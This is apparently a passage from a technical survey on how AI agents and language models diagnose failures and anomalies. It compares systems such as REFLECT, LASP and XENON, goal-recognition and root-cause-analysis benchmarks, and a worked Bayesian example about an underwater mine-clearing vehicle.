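A robot may notice a failure well after its cause. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a robot boiling water drops the pot at 00:36, on the way from the sink. At 00:44 it reaches the stove and tries to put the pot down. A model given only the scene at the stove could detect that the pot was missing, but not determine why.

REFLECT therefore keeps a record at several levels of detail. Programs turn camera images into lists of objects with their states and positions, and turn sounds into labels such as "something drops". The system then saves the moments when something changed, and makes a shorter summary with only the scene at the end of each subgoal. GPT-4 checks the short summary first. When it finds the first failed subgoal, it receives the timestamped record up to that point and explains the failure in a sentence or two. If every subgoal succeeded but the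 task still failed, the mistake is probably in the plan, so GPT-4 receives the original plan, the final state and the goal instead. It can then find, for example, that the robot put the pot on one burner and lit another.

When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the short summary, without the detailed record, the share of simulated execution failures that the robot repaired fell from 79.1 to 51.2 per cent. The record depends on the robot's sensors. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) used REFLECT as a baseline for explaining failures, but had to leave out sound because the robot had no microphone.

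The DEPS explainer receives much less information. Its prompt contains the failed action, the current inventory and three worked examples. In one example, the agent has tried to mine iron ore without a tool. The explanation is that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, the inventory has none, and the agent needs to make one first. The statement that the agent needs to make a pickaxe goes beyond explanation, since it names the next subgoal.

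All three examples attribute the failure to a missing item. But the program that controlled the agent's movements often failed even with the right items. Given a stone pickaxe, it obtained one iron ore in only 40 per cent of attempts. The prompt doesn't include whether ore was nearby or whether the agent got stuck, so the model has little basis for proposing such causes.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a robot that opens a locked door by turning a key with one hand while pushing with the other in *Which Hand Was Late?*. The push must exceed a hidden threshold while the key is turned. They trained simple classifiers on each sensor's data to detect which hand was late, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier for the torque sensor on the key hand's wrist scored 1.0 for that hand but only 0.75 for the pushing hand. Classifiers using joint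 positions from both arms scored at least 0.97 for either hand.

They then looked at attempts in which the hands had missed each other and the push might also have been too weak. When the key hand was late, the best possible score for telling whether the push was too weak was exactly 0.5. The robot pushed equally hard every time it tried a given door, so only the hidden threshold determined whether that was enough. A better model would not help, because the evidence does not exist until the robot tries something else. Remus could face the same problem if a mine that drifted into the lane looked identical to one a submarine had laid there.

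### LASP: turning a cause into a planning rule

LASP's explanations become facts that a symbolic planner can use. LASP defines its planning task as P = (O, R, s_0, g, A), which splits the classical model Σ into the known objects O, their properties R and the actions A.

Chen and colleagues assume that the objects, the properties and the preconditions may be incomplete, but that the effects and the goal are correct. In their main example, the robot has to heat some milk that is in a bottle unsuitable for the microwave. The action model lacks the rule that liquid must go into something that can hold it, so the planner decides to pour the milk onto a sandwich. LASP then works as follows:

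1. The pouring fails, and LASP receives a description of the result: the milk has soaked the sandwich and spilled onto the table.
2. GPT-4 receives the task, the previous actions, the failed action and this description, and lists possible causes. The first is that the robot misinterpreted its instructions and should have poured the milk into a container.
3. A second prompt turns this cause into a precondition in English, that the target of pouring must be a container.
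4. A third prompt asks whether the planner's existing properties can express this. In this case they cannot.
5. A fourth prompt translates the precondition into planning language as (is-container ?obj2). To find out which objects are containers, LASP looks for the environment's most similar property, which is whether an object can contain liquid, and copies its values.
6. The planner searches again. Since it knows of no suitable container, a fifth prompt chooses one from the objects in the room, and GPT-4 picks a cup.
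7. The robot carries out the new plan. If the same error recurs, LASP discards the change and tries the next cause on the list. If a different error occurs, it keeps the change and starts again on the new error.

The explanation that led to the right answer wrongly attributed the failure to misinterpreted instructions. The robot's planner had followed its action model exactly, but that model was incomplete. The useful part of the explanation was the remark about a container, which the next prompt turned into a rule. An explanation can therefore help repair a plan even if it gets the cause of the failure wrong.

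Chen and colleagues tested LASP on nine cases across four tasks. Seven cases lacked one important precondition and two lacked two, and some also lacked a property or an object. They compared LASP with three systems in which a language model writes the plan. LMZSP plans once, Inner Monologue can replan after an error, up to twice, and ProgPrompt writes the plan as program code. All four systems used GPT-4. The baselines were run five times per task, and LASP five times per case.

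| Task (steps in the best plan) | LASP | ProgPrompt | Inner Monologue | LMZSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating milk (13) | 85% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Heating a sandwich (10) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Storing fruit (3) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Serving fruit (2) | 100% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

LASP failed in three of its 45 runs, all on the milk task. In these runs, GPT-4 found the right precondition but then wrongly judged that the existing properties could express it.

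The comparison shows that a symbolic planner with a nearly complete action model handled long tasks better than GPT-4 did in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that the explanations helped, because LASP also planned differently from the baselines. The error descriptions may also have made explaining easier by hinting at the answer, since GPT-4 wrote them after being told which condition the action had violated.

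LASP revises its plan and its knowledge, but never its goal. The corrected plan starts again with opening the fridge, and no step deals with the milk on the table. A goal-reasoning agent might have added the goal of cleaning it up.

Whereas LASP assumes that the effects in the action model are right, the later *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) prompts language models for single edits that add or remove a precondition or an effect. One version of the prompt gives the language model only the faulty action model, and the other adds example plans that should succeed or fail. Similar errors occur when a language model writes the action model itself. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined 27 errors that a system based on OpenAI's o3-mini had failed to fix, and traced most of the simulation errors to missing or wrong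 preconditions or effects. Many such mistakes stay hidden until a later action exposes them.

To explain the mine at location-e, Remus needs a hypothesis about a particular event that happened while it was elsewhere. A missing precondition would not provide that, because LASP's rules describe how actions work in general.

### Choosing a cause from fixed classes

Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, offer a more structured alternative to free explanation, based on real underwater missions. They studied reports from about 450 dives by Sentry, a research vehicle that typically works for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Their scheme describes each failure in three parts:

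- The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a human mistake.
- The condition links the failure to some state of the vehicle or its surroundings. It records whether the failure came before, during or after that state, whether it was constant or intermittent, and whether the state caused it or only coincided with it.
- The effect is abortive if the mission ended, deviative if the vehicle behaved differently from the plan, and degradative if its condition worsened without yet changing its behaviour.

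On one dive, for example, a methane sensor mounted outside the vehicle caused uneven drag, and Sentry drifted off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. Under the scheme, this would presumably count as a hardware failure during fast travel with a deviative effect. A planner could use the condition directly by keeping to a lower speed whenever the sensor is fitted, as the operators did by hand on the following surveys.

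Thierauf and Scheutz also cite a 2021 scheme by Staley and Scheutz that classifies disturbances by how an agent can respond. The classification depends on whether a disturbance is permanent, whether it has an impact, and whether the agent can predict, detect, avoid or mitigate it. If a vehicle briefly loses contact with its ship, it can wait or keep moving until the signal returns. If a drone can predict a thunderstorm, it can plan a route around the storm.

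Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, read the dive reports and answered fixed-choice questions about them. They agreed completely on 264 of 387 classifications, or 68 per cent, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. Of 445 dives, 192 departed from the plan in some way, but only 24 failed. No single type of cause accounted for most of the failures.

Fixed classes make it easy to count failures, compare two models' answers and write a program that responds to each class. However, the models in this study had an easier task than Remus would, because they read accounts that people wrote after the dive, often with the cause already stated. Thierauf and Scheutz found timing and causation hard to judge even from these reports, and they leave building the scheme into a working robot to future research.

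### A prompt for the mine at location-e

The following prompt is illustrative, as are the facts about the weather and the current. It combines the expected state, the observed state, recent actions and domain facts:

> An underwater vehicle is clearing mines from a shipping lane. Its remaining goals are to clear area GA2 and return home. It expected open water at location-e, but its sonar detected an object there and classifies it as a mine. The vehicle recently cleared GA1, passed a mine at location-b, outside the lane, and left it there, then moved to location-e. A survey five days ago found no mines at location-e, and there was a storm two days ago. The current runs from GA2 towards location-e. Mines in this area are moored to the seabed. Give three different causes that could explain the observation. For each, write one sentence, a logical fact using only the relations drifted-from, laid-by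 and misidentified-as, and a cause class (hardware, software, environmental or human). If the facts do not favour any cause, say so.

The next table gives three illustrative answers in all three formats.

| Free text | Logical fact | Cause class |
|---|---|---|
| The storm broke a mine loose from GA2, and the current carried it into the lane. | (drifted-from mine1 GA2) | environmental |
| An enemy submarine laid the mine after the last survey. | (laid-by mine1 submarine1) | environmental, as the nearest fit |
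| The object is a lost fishing float that the sonar software classified as a mine. | (misidentified-as float1 mine) | software |

The cause class separates the float from the two real mines, which is enough for Remus to decide whether to look at the object again. But the classes suit robot faults better than events in a contested harbour. None covers hostile action, so the scheme cannot distinguish the drifting mine from the enemy's mine.

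The logical facts distinguish all three causes, but they are useful only if another part of the agent has a rule for each relation. They also restrict the model to causes that the designer expected. A tangled fishing net that the vehicle had already damaged would fit none of the three relations well. One remedy, suggested by LASP's third prompt, is to ask whether the existing vocabulary can express the cause and to extend it if not. Free text avoids this restriction and keeps details such as the storm, but a program cannot act on it without further translation. An agent could reasonably request all three forms and use the text for its human operators and the other two for its own planning.

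### What the explanation adds

The next table shows which steps of the goal-driven autonomy cycle each of the four main systems performs, and what happened when the researchers removed the explanation or its nearest equivalent.

| System | Steps performed | Result without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LASP | detects failed actions, explains them, replans | no such test reported |
| DEPS | detects failed steps, explains them, replans, ranks subgoals | success on household tasks fell from 76% to 52%; the test also removed the description of the failure |
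| REFLECT | detects failed subgoals, explains them, replans | repairs fell from 79.1% to 41.9% for execution failures and from 80.7% to 56.1% for planning failures |
| AESOP | detects anomalies, judges the danger, picks a listed fallback | no causal explanation to remove; without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy in judging danger fell from 90% to 79% |

REFLECT provides the clearest evidence. In one case, a mug would not fit into a coffee machine because a cup was already there. GPT-4 planned to move the cup first when it was given an explanation of the failure, but repeated the original plan when it was not. However, the explanation was also the only part of the planning prompt that described earlier events. Without it, the planner had only the original plan, the final state and the goal. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from losing that history. A fairer test would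 have given the planner the full record without an explanation.

The DEPS figures come from ten tasks in a text-based household simulation, with five runs each. The gain was uneven, with success rising from 30 to 100 per cent at cooling an object and putting it away but falling from 100 to 93 per cent at simple pick-and-place tasks. In Minecraft, DEPS succeeded in 48.6 per cent of attempts on average across 71 tasks, against 25.8 per cent for the best of five other language-model planners. Part of this lead came from the component that chooses the nearest subgoal, since DEPS averaged 39.4 per cent without it. Wang and colleagues also limited how often the agent could replan, and with no replanning its success on the most basic tasks fell from 79.8 to 28.6 per cent. None of these Minecraft tests shows how much explaining a failure helps beyond simply trying again.

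In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a program instead of the language model to explain failures. The only feedback their agent, XENON, gets is whether each step succeeded. For each item, the program counts the successes and failures of the three possible actions: mining, crafting and smelting. It rules out an action once its failures exceed its successes by two. If it has ruled out all three, it treats the item's ingredient list as wrong and replaces it with a list drawn from similarly named items that the agent has already obtained. XENON can thus distinguish a wrong action from wrong ingredients, which the DEPS prompt does not help the language model do.

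In a text-only version of Minecraft, XENON learned the correct ingredients for 97 per cent of 67 items. When Lee and colleagues had the language model correct the ingredient lists instead, the figure was 57 per cent, barely above the 53 per cent without any correction. The model scored 93 per cent at correcting actions under the normal rules, but 12 per cent when the experimenters changed which actions worked. This matters for surprises, because a surprise may mean that the world no longer matches what the model learned in training. However, the model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small and now old, and a current large model might correct itself far better.

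On a separate benchmark of long Minecraft tasks, XENON succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts when it relied on the ingredients it had learned for each item, and 79 per cent when it was given the correct ones. DEPS scored 22 per cent, but Lee and colleagues took that figure from another paper, and the two agents differ in much more than how they explain failures.

Other recent work trains models specifically to diagnose robot failures. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered successful robot runs to create about 36,000 examples of failure, and trained a model on them to check both plans and their execution. Adding this model to a robot controlled by a language model raised success rates in simulation and on real hardware. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) describes a model that diagnoses failures from camera images and guides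 the robot with written instructions and symbols drawn on the image.

Bonin and colleagues object that such training data mostly covers one arm, one object and a cause that is visible in the scene. Their two-handed robot often failed for two reasons at once, and naming only one of them helped little. Over 386 failed attempts, a diagnosis that named a single cause led to 211 repairs within two tries. A simpler policy checked only whether the two hands had acted at the same time, made the matching correction, and corrected both problems if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as a policy given the true cause. Knowing the true cause did save time, since that policy made 289 repairs on the first try and the simpler one made 200. A rough diagnosis may therefore be enough for an agent that can safely try again, but Remus may not get a second try with a mine.

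They also asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which hand had been late, using three wordings of the question. Depending on the wording, its answers scored from 0.47 to 0.98 for the key hand and from 0.37 to 0.97 for the pushing hand. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored about 0.98 for both, so the model had extracted the right information from the images even when its answers didn't reflect it.

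## Checking an explanation before acting on it

A drifting mine, a mine laid by a submarine and a misidentified float could all produce the same sonar contact at location-e, and a language model can describe any of them fluently. When several causes predict an observation equally well, the choice between them depends on how likely each one was before the observation.

A language model's estimates of what is likely come largely from its training text, which reflects what people write about and may differ a good deal from what happens in a particular harbour. The model may also repeat familiar associations even when the evidence contradicts them, as the small model did when Lee and colleagues changed the rules of Minecraft.

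### Weighing evidence about goals

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models use evidence as it accumulates. In goal recognition, a program sees some of an agent's actions and infers the agent's goal. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples and no training for the task.

Each problem consisted of the formal rules of a planning domain, an initial state, a list of candidate goals and an ordered list of observed actions. The model gave every candidate a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, then listed the goals tied for the highest score and explained its reasoning. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those listed.

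The problems came from four domains. Blocks World involves stacking blocks, with about 20 candidate goals per problem. Campus has short plans and only two candidate goals. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots has very long plans with many interdependent objects. The models were given 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the agent's actions, and the missing actions could come from anywhere in the sequence. There were 429 problems at each partial level and 163 at the full level.

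For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues ran a symbolic method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. If L(G) is the set of landmarks for goal G and O is the sequence of observed actions, then

score(G, O) = |{l ∈ L(G) : l ∈ O}| / |L(G)|

Each goal's score is the fraction of its landmarks that the agent has already performed. The true goal's score tends to rise relative to the others as more actions are observed.

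| Actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS and the landmark method improved steadily with more evidence. GPT-5.4 dipped early but improved overall, and GPT-4o ended almost where it began. Qwen often returned nothing usable, so its figures are little evidence of how well it reasons. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on prior associations and that the better models integrated the evidence.

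Accuracy alone overstates the performance of a model that lists many goals. Given 10 per cent of the actions, GPT-OSS listed 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method 1.3. Precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals listed, was 28 per cent for GPT-OSS and 39 per cent for landmarks. Given all the actions, GPT-OSS had the higher precision, at 94 per cent against 89. On Campus, GPT-4o's accuracy was 100 per cent at every level of evidence, but at the lowest level it listed an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals, which made a correct answer almost certain.

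The same measure suggests that GPT-4o used some of the evidence, though poorly. Its lists shrank from 4.1 goals to 1.8 while its accuracy stayed level, and its precision doubled from 16 to 32 per cent. If the lists had been random, the chance that they contained the true goal would have fallen from roughly 30 per cent to under 20 per cent as they shrank.

Another odd result is that GPT-OSS, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model. GPT-OSS produced roughly six to nine times as much output per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged about 1,200 tokens (word fragments), and much of that must have been spent listing the candidates and their scores. The difference in performance may therefore reflect how much each model reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 might have done much better with more reasoning.

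### Reasons that contradict the scores

Some of the written explanations did not match the scores above them. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-4o was given a single action, putting down block D. It scored all the candidate goals equally and wrote that none specified a position for D, though several mentioned D. In another problem, the observed action was placing block O on block R. GPT-4o wrote that this favoured goals with O on R, but again gave every goal the same score.

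In a third case, which included 70 per cent of the actions, GPT-4o's stated reasoning required block A to be on block W in the final state, but the model gave a score of 1.0 to a goal with block O on W. Only one block can sit directly on another in this domain, so the goal contradicted the reasoning.

When the observed actions did not follow from one another, GPT-OSS ignored the gaps in some problems, but in others it labeled the sequence impossible and scored every goal equally. The prompt partly caused this inconsistency because it did not mention that actions might be missing from the list.

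The required format put the scores before the explanation, so the explanation could not have guided them. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately, and they leave open whether asking for the reasons first would help. For an agent like Remus, this means that a sensible paragraph about currents and moorings does not show that the model used those facts to choose a cause.

### From goals to anomalies

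Inferring a goal from actions resembles explaining an anomaly because both involve reasoning from effects back to a cause. A goal leads to actions much as a storm sets mines adrift, and in both cases several causes may fit what the observer has seen.

Explaining the anomaly is harder than recognising a goal. The models in this study chose from a list that always contained the right answer, and every action they saw had really happened. Remus has no such list, and its sonar can be wrong. Landmarks, the steps an agent must take to reach its goal, also have no obvious counterpart, because a storm has no goal. A high score in goal recognition is therefore only weak evidence that a model would explain the mine correctly, but a low score is more worrying because the conditions were so favourable.

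*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska, 2013) distinguishes explaining a fact from explaining why somebody believes it. Wet grass does not explain rain, because it does not cause rain, but it can explain why somebody believes that it rained. Similarly, the storm and the submarine would explain why there is a mine at location-e, while the float would explain why Remus believes there is one. An agent that asks only how the mine got there assumes that the sonar was right.

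### Diagnosis aboard a simulated ship

Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, compared language models with a symbolic system on a task in which a robot diagnoses a fault. In their robot architecture, HARMONIC, a lower layer controls movement and an upper layer does the reasoning. The upper layer is normally OntoAgent, their own program, which reasons using a hand-built description of concepts and causes. They replaced OntoAgent with each of six models in turn: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

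In the only scenario, a mechanic reports that a ship's engine is overheating, and the robot helps find the cause and then fetches a new thermostat. OntoAgent finds two causes of overheating in its knowledge base, a blocked pipe and a broken thermostat. It gives each a weight of 0.5, then searches the maintenance log and finds that the thermostat is old.

Each model did five trials with only its own knowledge and five in which it could also retrieve OntoAgent's procedures in plain English, for 60 trials in all.

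| Measure | Own knowledge | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed causes before reading the log | 7% | 70% |
| Expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis | 43% | 93% |
| Unsupported factual claims per trial | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Set off before confirming which part to fetch and where it was | 100% | 60% |
| Chose the search command that stops at the part by itself | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 47% | 83% |

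Oruganti and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the architecture of language models, since the procedures had supplied the missing knowledge. They note that Opus 4.6 retrieved the diagnostic procedure in every trial where it could but never followed it.

The comparison is built around the evaluators' own system, OntoAgent. OntoAgent's run through the scenario defines the correct behaviour, so it scores perfectly by construction. To pass the main diagnostic measure, a model must propose causes before it opens the log, as OntoAgent does. A model that read the log first and correctly identified the old thermostat as the cause would fail that measure, and no measure records whether the diagnosis was right. OntoAgent's builders had also given it the relevant causes of overheating in advance. With one scenario and five near-identical trials per cell, the results cannot show how either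 approach would handle a fault that nobody had encoded.

The figures on uncertainty depend much less on OntoAgent. With the procedures, the models hedged about twice as often but made just as many unsupported claims, so an agent should not treat "possibly" or "it may be" in an explanation as a sign that the model has checked the explanation.

### Finding the cause of software failures

Software offers a better test because experimenters can cause a failure themselves and then score the diagnosis. A large web service consists of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one often causes errors in another. Root-cause analysis means tracing those errors back to the fault.

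*ITBench-AA* (2026), from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gives models 59 such tasks, each with saved alerts, logs and configuration files from an incident. An answer that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the named components that were causes. If an incident has two causes, naming both along with two other components scores 0.5, while naming only one cause scores 0.

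In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led ITBench-AA with 47 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2 per cent, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. In the May results, longer investigations did not give better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46. Models that kept investigating tended to list symptoms as causes.

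Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, report higher scores under a more lenient rule, by which an answer is correct if only the first component it names is a true cause. They tested 90 cases collected from eight public datasets. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through the coding agent Codex, scored highest, at 88.9 per cent. They could not afford to test the newest Claude models.

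The main comparison was between letting a model investigate freely and making it follow a procedure. On three mid-priced models, simple set-ups that left the reasoning to the model averaged 65 to 77 per cent. Published agents with hand-designed procedures averaged 16 to 53 per cent, and methods without a language model averaged 6 to 39 per cent.

One case shows how following a procedure can miss the cause of a fault. A service called inventory stopped receiving calls, so it produced no errors. Errors appeared instead in another service, cart, where the number of log lines about refused connections to inventory rose from 43 to 609. All three simple set-ups found those lines and named inventory as the cause. An agent called FoA blamed cart, because it followed a generic procedure that does not include reading logs. A statistical method that looks for rising measurements ranked inventory's falling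 call count second to last of 373. Bi and colleagues had withheld the type of fault, which FoA normally uses to pick its procedure, so this case is somewhat unfair to FoA. Still, the decisive evidence was that calls to inventory had stopped, and a fixed list of checks can easily leave out that kind of evidence.

A correct answer may also rest on too little evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) specified the facts an investigator would need to establish for each of 754 failures, and tested eleven models. The best accuracy was 78 per cent on one software system and 68 per cent on the other. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1 and 29.4 per cent of cases respectively. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark also found that many correct diagnoses lacked support. An agent that acts on such a diagnosis gets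 the right result this time, but it could not tell from its log if its next guess were wrong.

### Checks that need no new information

An agent can start by checking whether the explanation is consistent with everything observed so far, since this check takes the least effort. If the model has to cite a log entry for each claim, a program can do much of the checking by confirming that the entry exists and that the supposed cause came before its effect. In the harbour example, a survey five days ago found no mine at location-e, so any explanation in which the mine arrived before the survey fails, unless the survey missed it.

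Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) recommend such checks in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a study of how six open models went wrong in root-cause analysis. They defined 16 reasoning failures, including invented evidence and causes that come after their effects, and had GPT-5 label them in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. A model was at least 45 per cent less likely to reach the right diagnosis when it had fixed on one hypothesis too early or kept a claim that later evidence contradicted. The models were older and mostly weak at the task, so newer ones may make these mistakes less often.

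The conclusion should also follow from the stated reasons. Checking this would have caught GPT-4o's error about blocks A and O. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a judge that rejects an answer if its parts contradict one another, if its conclusion does not follow from the written reasoning, or if its only support is that the user believes it. Such checks cannot establish whether the premises are true.

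The storm, the submarine and the float all pass these tests, so the next check is to simulate each cause. Suppose GA2 is 3 kilometres from location-e and the storm was 48 hours ago. A current of 0.1 metres per second could carry a loose mine about 17 kilometres in that time, so the storm explanation is feasible. At 0.01 metres per second, the mine could drift only 1.7 kilometres, and the agent could discard that explanation. Simulation also produces predictions to test. A storm that freed one mine may have freed others, whereas a submarine might have laid several along the lane. The reliability of these results depends on how well the simulation models currents and moorings.

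The third check compares the causes that remain. *Towards Solving the Multiple Extension Problem* (2013) describes an efficient way to do this when a program builds explanations from assumptions. Each unfinished explanation has an upper bound on its probability, which starts at 1 and falls as the program adds assumptions. The program always works on the explanation with the highest bound. It can stop once a finished explanation's probability is at least as high as every remaining bound, because further assumptions could only make the other explanations less likely.

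If a language model compares the candidates, their order matters. The models in the goal-recognition study paid less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first. Shuffling the list and asking again would expose some of this bias. Agreement between repeated answers is only limited evidence that they are right. Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna three times on every case. About a third of the cases came out right in some runs and wrong in others, but the model's two multi-step set-ups also got 14 to 16 per cent of cases wrong all three times.

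### When another sensor reading is worthwhile

If the agent still cannot decide, it can collect more evidence. Suppose Remus can circle the object and use its sonar to look for a loose cable trailing below it. A mine that broke its mooring would usually have one, a newly laid mine usually would not, and a lost float might trail a rope that looks similar.

Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of a cause c after a result r:

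P(c | r) = P(r | c) P(c) / Σ P(r | c′) P(c′)

where the sum runs over all the causes c′.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of seeing a cable | Prior × chance | Updated, cable seen | Updated, no cable seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted from GA2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Laid by a submarine | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Misidentified float | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

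The products add up to 0.51, which is the overall chance of seeing a cable. Dividing each product by 0.51 gives the fifth column. The last column comes from the same calculation, using the chances of not seeing a cable (0.20, 0.90 and 0.70).

Whether the reading is worth taking depends on what a mistake costs. Assume that each cause calls for a different response, that the wrong response wastes 10 hours, and that Remus acts on the likeliest cause. If it acts now, it has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong and expects to lose 5 hours. If it looks first, it will choose drifting after seeing a cable and the float after seeing none. Its chance of being right is then 0.40 + 0.21 = 0.61, and its expected loss falls to 3.9 hours. The reading saves 1.1 hours on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. In general, another reading pays when

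C × [Σ_r max_c P(r | c) P(c) − max_c P(c)] > k

where C is the cost of a wrong response and k is the cost of the reading.

Suppose a reading takes half an hour, which makes the first one worth taking, and Remus sees a cable. A second, independent reading from a new angle could not change which explanation Remus acts on, because even if it showed no cable, drifting would still be more probable than the float, at 0.50 to 0.39. The expected time saved, on the left side of the formula, is therefore zero, and Remus should act without a second reading. If the first reading had shown no cable, the float would be only slightly more probable, at 0.43 to 0.37. A second reading would then save about 39 minutes on average, more than the half hour it takes, so Remus should look again.

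Unequal losses can reverse the decision about whether to check. Suppose that overlooking an enemy's minefield loses the equivalent of 100 hours, while every other mistake still loses 10. After seeing a cable, Remus estimates only a 4 per cent chance of a submarine, but that chance now accounts for most of its expected loss of 5.7 hours. A second reading would cut the expected loss to 3.7 hours, because a negative result would make Remus switch to the submarine response. The reading is now worth about two hours, but was worth nothing when all mistakes lost the same amount of time.

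The calculation assumes that the probabilities are reasonable and the list of causes is complete. The chances of seeing a cable could come from sonar trials, and the priors from records of the area. Taking the priors from a language model would bring back the problem of familiar associations. A cause missing from the list, such as a tangled net, has a probability of zero, which no reading can raise. The agent should therefore reserve some probability for "something else". It should also not treat two readings from the same position as independent, since whatever distorted the first would probably distort the second.

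### Asking a person

An operator can be treated as a slow but accurate sensor. If no cable showed up and the operator could identify the cause with certainty, the answer would save Remus about 5.7 hours under the equal costs above, so surfacing to make contact and waiting for a reply would be worthwhile only if it took less time than that. The figure leaves out the possibility that the operator will think of a cause that is not on the list.

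The operator needs to see the evidence as well as the conclusion. Chajewska cites experiments in which medical students used a program that diagnosed diseases. The students trusted the program more when it explained its diagnoses, but they were also more confident in disagreeing when an explanation didn't cover every aspect of the case. So a message from Remus should list anything its preferred cause doesn't explain.

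It may be unwise to let the language model decide when to ask for information. In the shipboard trials, the mechanic could have told the robot which thermostat to fetch and where to find it, but every model that relied on its own knowledge sent the robot off before confirming both details. OntoAgent asked because it compares each plan's requirements with the information it has before it acts. A program could impose the same rule on a language model by blocking any consequential action until the model has named a cause and the expected loss has fallen below a set limit.

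## Turning an explanation into a new goal

An agent that has explained an anomaly can carry on as before, change its plan or adopt a new goal. Adopting a new goal is usually the most disruptive response because it takes time and energy from the agent's existing goals. To decide whether it needs one, the agent can predict what would happen if it pursued its current goals and ignored the anomaly. If the anomaly would block the current plan, the agent needs a new plan. If the agent would achieve its goals but something its operators care about would still be in danger, it needs a new goal. Otherwise, it can ignore the anomaly.

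By this test, Remus can ignore the mine at location-b but needs a new goal for the one at location-e, which would still endanger ships after Remus had cleared both areas and gone home. The answer can change with the explanation. If a storm broke the mine at location-b loose and the current is carrying it towards the lane, Remus should no longer ignore it.

### Which surprises deserve a response

Kondrakunta and colleagues measured the benefit of separating harmless anomalies from problems by comparing three agents in the simulated harbour. The baseline agent pursued only its original goals and ignored every anomaly. The eager agent cleared every unexpected mine it met. The goal-driven agent cleared an unexpected mine only if it lay in the shipping lane. Six ships tried to cross, setting off 0 to 2 simulated seconds after the vehicle. The researchers used low, medium and high densities of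 mines, ran each scenario ten times and counted the ships that arrived safely.

When the ships left at the same time as the vehicle, very few got through, whichever agent was clearing the mines. After half a second, all three agents had cleared GA1. The baseline agent was heading for GA2, the eager agent had also cleared the mines it met outside the lane, and the goal-driven agent had also cleared some of the lane. At medium and high densities, the goal-driven agent got two more ships across than the eager agent. At low density, they performed almost identically because the eager agent had few irrelevant mines to clear. Delays longer than 1.5 seconds made no difference because every agent had finished by then.

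In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents earned a point for each mine they cleared inside the lane, including those in GA1 and GA2, and nothing for mines outside it. The simulation had 50 mines and a range of deadlines.

| Deadline | Baseline agent | Eager agent | Goal-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 70 seconds | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 80 seconds | 10 | 11 | 17 |

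The eager agent started slowly because it stopped for every mine on its way to the lane. The baseline agent did better at first, but stayed idle once it had cleared both areas.

Both experiments favour the goal-driven agent by design. A mine outside the lane never earned a point or endangered a ship, and the agent's hand-written pattern already distinguished mines inside the lane from those outside it. The results therefore measure how much time an agent saves when its designers have already specified which surprises matter. They provide little evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar hazard such as a fishing net.

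Responding to everything can use up resources other than time. In the group's second simulation, the agent runs an institution with a budget of $4,000 and tries to improve its reputation by enacting policies at $25 each. Employees may object, and settling a disagreement uses up money and reputation. The agent should therefore negotiate only when a disagreement could lead to a strike.

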